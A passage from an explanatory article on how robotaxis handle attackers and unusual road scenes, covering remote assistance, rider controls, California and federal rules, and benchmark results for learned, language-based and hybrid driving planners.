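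Both decisions either stopped the car or kept it stopped. Staff may stop a car, but they may not make it set off close to a person. This principle is coherent because pulling over is a routine manoeuvre, while setting off beside someone can crush their foot. It also limits the harm from a mistake, as long as stopping is harmless.

Stopping can cause harm even when the danger is inside the car. In July 2026 Waymo contacted police in San Mateo about two teenagers who were drinking and firing toy guns in the back of a car. Officers who expect a real gun may react violently to a toy.

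Stefano Scalia had a similar fear in November, when he got into a Waymo in San Francisco and found a loaded pistol on the seat. According to CBS News' *San Francisco Waymo passenger finds loaded gun in robotaxi*, he unloaded it and contacted support. He later had the car pull over so he could call the police himself, because he worried that Waymo and the officers would think he was armed. Waymo said a specialist had called 911 and assured Scalia that the police would hear he was innocent. His experience also suggests that Waymo's checks miss some guns.

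Even if Waymo changed its policy on attackers, its staff would have few ways to get a rider away. They could suggest a path, but the software might not follow it while someone was close to the car. Waymo's tool for leaving fast roads moves the car at 2 mph, which is slower than walking. Tesla's limit for direct control is 10 mph, about the pace of a fast run, so its staff might be able to get a rider away from someone on foot. Tesla told Markey that direct control is for moving a car in "a compromising position", but gave no example involving an attack.

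Waymo's staff can also play recorded messages to people outside, either asking them to back up because the car needs more space or warning them that the authorities are coming. The request might work well on people leaving a concert, most of whom would be happy to step aside, but it probably won't move an attacker who is blocking the car on purpose.

### A button for the rider

Besides the horn and the prompt for urgent help, Waymo riders can use the car's screen to lock the doors, ask the car to pull over or call rider support. The phone app has a button for calling 911. Waymo says it typically answers calls and chats within 60 seconds. At the destination, a "Pull ahead" button moves the car to the next suitable stopping place, which helps if someone threatening is waiting at the kerb. None of these controls lets a rider make the car drive away from an attacker mid-trip.

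An emergency button could move the rider to the front of the support queue and immediately show staff the camera images. Staff could then quickly approve the car leaving by a clear path with a smaller margin than usual.

If riders pressed the button by mistake or as a joke once in 10,000 rides, California's 1.5 million Waymo rides a month would produce 150 false calls. Based on the rough estimate from filmed incidents, real attacks might add ten, so only one call in 16 would be real. That is too few to justify driving at people just because a rider pressed the button, but staff could easily check every call, since there would be only about five a day.

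Deliberate misuse is harder to deal with. A rider in a hurry could use the button to make the car squeeze past pedestrians. The two young people with the gun could have pressed it to escape the police, so a stop ordered by staff or officers would have to override the button. Someone holding another rider captive could press it too. Waymo could reduce that danger by letting staff choose the destination, such as a police station.

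A button that depends on staff would fail when the mobile network is down. The car could then drive away at the rider's request, without staff approval, if the software found a completely clear path, and otherwise stay where it was. A false alarm would do little harm in that case, since the car would only do what it does on an ordinary trip.

### California's operating rules

California adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* says the emergency response provisions take effect on 1 July. The DMV's summary mentions no time limit for answering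 riders or the cars, although a car waiting for an answer could be blocking a fire engine.

Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the companies an electronic message. Each company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Some cars may be unable to leave, like the robotaxis that blocked one another in December. The rule should work better for keeping other cars out, if officials send the message before the streets fill up.

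The rules set licensing and training standards for remote staff, with separate requirements for those who drive and those who only assist. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* applies these standards to commercial services as well as to testing. Companies must also report when their cars become immobilised, and the DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed and operating area, and the weather it drives in. Separately, the CPUC approved Waymo's passenger safety plan on 14 August.

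Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that the consequences are what matter. The DMV's power to restrict a fleet is a stronger incentive, since losing access to part of its market costs a company far more than a ticket.

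Federal rules are less advanced. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the use of remote staff after receiving the companies' answers. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers that driverless cars kept getting in the way of police and other first responders. It called this a "functional insufficiency" and did not accept that it was just a rare edge case.

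The warning set no performance standard. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California that would require a 24-hour hotline with a 30-second response nationwide and let officials close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours. Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties. NHTSA has also begun collecting comments for new guidance that will cover remote assistance.

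## Learned planners in place of written rules

Remote staff can help a robotaxi only when its software requests help, and a large fleet can send requests faster than staff can answer them. A planner that handled strange scenes by itself would avoid both problems. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that learned planners are becoming able to do this. They say models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to roadworks, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians, although nobody programmed those responses. Yu and colleagues see more promise in models that reason about a scene in language. Such a model may be able to use general knowledge from text and images to work out what to do in a scene unlike any in its driving data.

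If either claim is right, engineers no longer have to write a response to every road situation, so it matters much less that nobody can list them all.

### One odd scene, three kinds of planner

Suppose a sofa has fallen off a van and is blocking an autonomous car's lane on a street with a solid centre line. A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume is dragging the sofa towards the kerb and stops to wave the car past.

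An end-to-end planner is a single neural network that turns camera images into a path, or directly into steering and acceleration. It doesn't have to label the sofa or the dinosaur. Engineers first train it to imitate human drivers, adjusting it until its output matches what the drivers did in recorded scenes. If those drivers slowed down and edged round mattresses and ladders, the network may do the same for a sofa. The wave can also influence it, because it receives the whole image instead of a short message such as "pedestrian, 30 metres". But if the recordings contain nobody in a dinosaur costume, the network may respond as it would to an inflatable advertisement, and pass too fast and too close.

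Nebot and Berrio Perez accept that imitation is weak in rare cases, because the recordings contain few of them and people respond to them inconsistently. Their remedy is a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which scores the network on the results of its actions, often in simulation. Engineers choose what earns points, such as a wide safety margin or a smooth ride.

A vision-language-action model first describes the scene in words and then chooses a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, writes a short reason for its next action, and a second network then uses the images and the reason to turn random noise into a path in ten steps (Seo and Joa, 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*). In the sofa scene, the reason might be "slow down and pass on the left because a person is moving furniture". The model is more likely to recognise the costume than a network trained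 only on driving, since pictures of people in dinosaur costumes are common online.

A hybrid combines a learned planner with written rules, a language model or both. In *LeAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a fast end-to-end planner first tries to get past the obstacle. If it fails, a safety controller stops the car. After a set wait, the software sends a language model a text description of the scene, including the type and rough direction of each object and which lanes are free. The language model picks an action from a fixed list, such as changing lane to the left, and a safety controller with looser margins carries it out at low speed. The system scored 71 points on a standard set of routes in the CARLA driving simulator. However, the language model never receives the images. If the perception software labels the dinosaur a bush, the language model gets a description of a bush, with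 no mention of the wave.

Reasoning also takes time. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language-based planner that produces a path in 43 milliseconds, or in 102 if it first writes up to ten tokens (words or parts of words). A car at 50 km/h travels 0.6 metres in the first case and 1.4 in the second. An earlier driving model needed 2.5 seconds, during which the car would travel 35 metres. Yu and colleagues call the conflict between slow reasoning and fast control unresolved. The delay matters less when a car has already stopped behind a sofa than when it is still approaching it.

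### Hazards edited into real scenes

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether planners react to hazards that were not in the original recording. They took 850 real scenes from the public nuScenes dataset and defined 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle or a collapsed road surface. They used an image editor to insert the hazards where they fitted, which produced 3,181 usable scenes. Seven planners then each chose a path for the original and edited versions of a scene, given the same route command and recent motion.

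The main measures are geometric. The unsafe rate is the share of scenes in which the space swept by the car enters the hazard region. Hazard clearance compliance, or HCC, gives each scene a score of

- 0 if the car enters the hazard region;
- d/D if it stays out, where d is its smallest distance from the region and D the required distance;
- 1 if d is at least D.

HCC is the average of these scores, so an HCC of 21% does not mean that a planner behaved correctly in 21% of scenes. The last column shows the average clearance in scenes where the planner stayed out, which is HCC divided by the share of those scenes.

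| Planner | Entered the hazard region | HCC | Clearance when it stayed out, as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78% | 21.0% | 96% |
| Impromptu VLA | 79% | 19.6% | 93% |
| LightEMMA | 80% | 18.7% | 91% |
| VAD | 80% | 13.9% | 70% |
| AutoVLA | 82% | 10.4% | 57% |
| OmniDrive | 83% | 9.5% | 57% |
| DrivoR | 92% | 4.9% | 62% |

Even the best planner, ST-P3, chose a path through the hazard in nearly four out of five scenes. It dates from 2022 and has no language model, so reasoning in language brought no clear advantage in this test.

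The planners' paths moved by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 metres in response to the edits, but often too little or in the wrong direction. One possible reason is that, as Waymo researchers have pointed out, a planner can do well on ordinary nuScenes scenes just by continuing its recent motion, without using the cameras. A planner that did this would drive straight into an inserted hazard.

This was an open-loop test, in which the planner chooses a path once and the car never drives it. A real car replans many times a second and might brake at the next attempt, so the results don't give a crash rate. They are still strong evidence that these seven models had not learned to avoid obstacles in general. None of the 21 hazards is an attack or a hostile crowd.

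### A better set of rules

Closed-loop tests are more demanding, because the simulator moves the car along the chosen path and the planner has to deal with the result. The closed-loop benchmark InterPlan adds vehicles, obstacles and new destinations to recorded scenes. Ghosh and colleagues ran three planners on it: a rule-based one (RAD), a learned one that uses language (LAD) and a combination of the two. LAD scored 40, RAD 72 and the combination 74, compared with 42 for the best earlier rule-based planner.

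Almost all of the improvement came from better rules. The earlier planner fixed its possible routes at the start and could not change lanes. RAD searches for routes again at every step and considers the neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic. If it detects that the car is blocked, it lowers the penalties for driving against the traffic direction or outside the normal driving area, so it would probably get past the sofa without identifying it.

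Ghosh and colleagues conclude that many "hard" test scenes are hard only because of their geometry, and that language helps with ambiguous interactions between road users. The first conclusion is well supported, but a gain of two points is weak evidence for the second. Their planners received a list of objects and positions instead of camera images, so the test does not cover recognising a person inside a costume.

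The planner in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to save time by writing out its reasoning only for scenes that a small network judges complex. It chooses one of three directions and one of four speed actions, and its answer counts as correct only if both match the reference. It was right in 80% of its main test scenes, but averaged only 65% across six smaller sets from other sources. These sets covered night driving, rain or snow, roadworks, complex junctions, dense traffic and road signs, with results ranging from 71% at night to 57% for signs.

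These conditions are much more ordinary than a man holding a robotaxi in place. In the outside sets, the first network also failed to recognise a quarter of the complex scenes, compared with about 7% in the main test. Those scenes got only a quick answer, just as a car that doesn't request remote help gets none.

### Waymo's rare scenes

Waymo has published a dataset for testing end-to-end planners on rare events. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company selected the clips. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and people then discarded about 70% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving. The dataset's 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, include animals, debris, people in uniform directing traffic, and pedestrians who do something unsafe specifically towards the driverless car.

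For each test clip, trained raters score three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10. A planner's path earns the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. Outside that margin, the score becomes

s × 10^−(x − 1)

where s is the raters' score and x is the planner's distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. At higher speeds the allowed sideways distance after three seconds is one metre. A planner that is 1.2 metres to the side of a perfect path therefore gets 6.3 at that moment instead of 10. The calculation uses the best match among the three paths and averages the results at three and five seconds, with a minimum of 4.

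In 2025 the best entry, *Poutine*, scored 7.99 on the hidden test clips. By October 2026 the best published score was 8.08, and Seo and Joa raised it to 8.14. The recorded drives scored 8.13 on the validation clips, which are a different set. By this measure, the best research models now plan about as well as the driver, human or software, in Waymo's recordings.

Serious failures may not show in the average, because a path that hits someone and a harmless path that no rater considered can both score 4. A planner that matched a perfect path in 69% of clips and scored 4 in the other 31% would also average about 8.14. The test is also open-loop, so small errors can't build up.

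### The distance from a working robotaxi

Closed-loop results show a bigger gap. Seo and Joa ran their improved version of Alpamayo 1.5 through 300 reconstructed drives of ten seconds each. It completed 262 without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 for the original. The improved version caused seven collisions in at most 50 minutes of simulated driving, or about one every seven minutes. The scenes may be harder than average, and the simulated images are imperfect, but no company could run a service with a collision rate close to that.

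*DriveZero* (2026) presents a planner trained by reward, without human demonstrations. The planner beat the recorded human driver's score of 94.8 on the NAVSIM benchmark, in which the surroundings do not react to the car. It averaged 46.6 in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that it had not trained on. The lower score is a reason to distrust claims of human-level driving that rest on tests like NAVSIM, although the two scales differ, so the drop does not directly measure lost ability.

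General-purpose models are further behind. *DrivingBench* (2026) tested vision-language models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course. One model, Astra, completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and swung more than five metres wide.

None of these results measures the planners in commercial service. Waymo's baseline for its dataset is a deliberately simplified model that was never trained on the company's internal driving data. Tesla's robotaxis already rely mostly on learned planning. The companies have far more data than academic researchers, and Waymo's cars also have lidar and remote help. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence about the method than about any particular fleet. They show that learning does not automatically produce sensible responses to strange scenes, and that a planner can do very well in tests where its decisions do not affect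 what happens next, then do worse in tests where they do.

### Elephants, tornadoes and simulated attackers

Engineers can generate strange scenes when too few occur on the road. In February 2026 Waymo introduced its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large number of videos, so it can generate things that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

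Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or change what the car does. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a lion, a tornado, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a flooded street with floating furniture. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo would have sensed. Engineers can replay a real encounter to find out whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding, a question that arises when someone blocks the car.

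These scenes are most useful for testing whether the software detects a strange object and keeps clear of it. The correct response to a car-sized tumbleweed is fairly obvious, and a tumbleweed doesn't react when the car moves. An attacker might, so the simulation needs an assumption about what he will do.

Suppose a planner earns 1 point if it creeps forward and the person steps aside, and loses 20 if it injures them. If people who stay put get hurt one time in ten, and p is the chance that someone steps aside, creeping forward is worth

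p − (1 − p) × 0.1 × 20 = 3p − 2

This is positive when p is above two thirds. If simulated people step aside 80% of the time, the planner learns to creep. If only 50% of real people do so, creeping does more harm than good. A more realistic image of the attacker would not reveal the mistake, because the error is in his simulated behaviour. Nebot and Berrio Perez also list simulation realism and reward design among the limits of this kind of training.

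### What attacks can teach a planner

A fleet's own recordings contain very few attacks. The few filmed incidents very roughly suggest about ten a month in California, which would be 120 a year among some 18 million rides. In most of the documented cases, the car stayed where it was until the attacker left or moved away. A planner that imitated those recordings would learn to wait, as the written rule already requires.

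Recordings of human drivers offer more variety but no clear standard. Willer drove slowly along a pavement to escape a gang, and the appeal court quashed his conviction. Lien ran over a motorcyclist who, according to his family, had stopped to help. Other drivers lock the doors and wait, or hand over their wallets. If half the drivers in a dataset reverse five metres and the other half push five metres forward, a network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is to stay still, although no driver did that. Newer planners avoid this by choosing among several distinct paths, but they tend to pick the most common response, which isn't necessarily the right one.

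Reinforcement learning does not need an example to copy, but someone has to decide how to score the results. Waymo's raters start each path at 10 points and deduct 2 for a safety violation, a breach of the law or a slow reaction, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when a path has several faults. *Poutine* used the resulting score as its training reward. Deducting as much for one safety violation as for two needless delays may work well enough for comparing plausible paths round a parked bus, but it would be alarming if a man were standing against the bumper. Correcting the scale would require deciding how many minutes of delay are worth one injury, which engineers also have to decide when they write a rule hierarchy.

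Reasoning in language is more useful here. A model with knowledge of what firefighters do might infer why one is breaking a robotaxi's window, and it might distinguish a frightened rider's friend from a robber. The car would then judge intent better, although attacks are so rare that most alarms from even a very accurate model would be false. Recognising a robber would still not determine how much risk the car may impose on that person.

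### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Thousands of cars running the same planner will tend to respond to the same scene in much the same way. If that response is to push past a person, the company has a policy of pushing past people in such scenes, even if nobody wrote it down. The company chose the training data and the reward and released the software, so it would have to answer for an injury much as it would if a written rule had caused it.

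A learned planner's policy is harder to examine than written rules. An engineer can read a rule that forbids the car to move towards a person, but has to test a learned planner to find out whether it follows the same rule. To be 95% confident that the planner moves towards a person in fewer than one scene in 100,000, engineers need about 300,000 trials in which it never does so. The result applies only to the kinds of scene they tested, and they need to repeat the tests after retraining. Large rule-based systems are also hard to check, since thousands of lines of code can interact in unintended ways, but engineers can at least trace which line caused a decision.

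Vision-language-action models generate text explaining their driving decisions, but this text is a poor record of why the car acted. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text affects the driving. They kept the images the same and edited the model's text, for example by replacing a decision to stop for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear. They then compared the resulting change in the car's planned trajectory with the change caused by a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Across four models, changing the meaning altered the trajectory only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, so the text may still have some influence.

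In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that inserted text affects different models' driving in different ways. ORION planned to travel less far when given text from a moment when it had braked. The same text with its words shuffled had almost the same effect, and the single word "depicts" repeated had nearly twice the effect, so ORION was not responding to the meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to meaning, travelling 20 metres less in about six seconds when given text about a car that wasn't there. Manalu and colleagues, however, included Alpamayo 1.5 among the models with weak links between text and driving. The simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effect as an upper limit.

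A strong link between reason and action has its own danger, because a wrong reason then produces a wrong path. Seo and Joa give an example in which Alpamayo's text calls for a lane change that the road does not offer, and the planned path follows it. Their method calculates each planning step twice, once with the reason and once without, and combines the results as

step = without + w × (with − without)

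where w is 0 to ignore the reason, 1 to use it normally and more than 1 to exaggerate it. A small trained model chooses w at each step. In the 300 simulated drives, the planner completed 243 with w fixed at 0, 252 with it fixed at 1 and 262 with the adjustable value. The written reason therefore helped somewhat, but the planner drove better when it did not always follow it fully.

Other researchers use written rules to make a learned planner's reasons more reliable. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) trains a model on reasons taken from a rule-based planner's record of its constraints, safety checks and scores. Yang and colleagues used written rules to reward their planner during training, such as that the car must slow down or stop for an obstacle directly ahead and must not accelerate when uncertain about an important object. This training raised the share of complex scenes in which the planner's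 reasoning matched its action from 62% to 97%, though the share fell to 85% on outside datasets. The rules still treat a man standing in front of the car as an obstacle directly ahead, so they require the car to slow down or stop for him.

### Written limits around a learned planner

Engineers can let a learned planner propose paths and use written limits to reject the dangerous ones. One limit can keep the car out of any occupied space and another can cap its speed near people, so engineers don't need a separate limit for each strange scene. The learned planner can adapt to unusual scenes, while the company can read the limits, test them separately and explain them to a regulator. This is probably the best available design. In the sofa scene, the learned planner can interpret the wave, and the written limits can keep the car off the person's feet.

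The limits depend on accurate detection. A check for occupied space will approve a path over a duck if the sensors or software have missed it. Luo and colleagues also found that written guidance can improve a learned model's choices. A general vision-language model chose an acceptable action in 71% of scenes when a second model used their written list of hazards to warn it, compared with 52% without the warnings. But the list contains 21 kinds of hazard, so a warning system built on it may miss hazards that aren't on it.

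Limits on a learned planner also bring back the original problem whenever they change what the car does. A limit that forbids the car to move towards people has no effect if the planner would wait for an attacker to leave, but it stops the car if the planner would push past him. The written rule then decides the outcome, however accurately the planner assessed the scene, and the rider stays trapped.

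Engineers could loosen the limit in an emergency, but they would have to define what counts as one. Zhang and colleagues' system loosens its margins after the car has waited a set time. This works for an abandoned sofa, but a person who has collapsed in the road may also still be there when the time runs out. Zhang and colleagues keep a basic check against collisions, because acting directly on a slow language model's decisions could be unsafe. That check should also stop the car from driving over the person or pushing through an attacker. RAD's exception is narrower, because it relaxes the rules about where the car may drive but keeps the collision penalty. It could let a car escape along an empty pavement, as Willer did, but would not help a rider whose attackers have blocked every way out.
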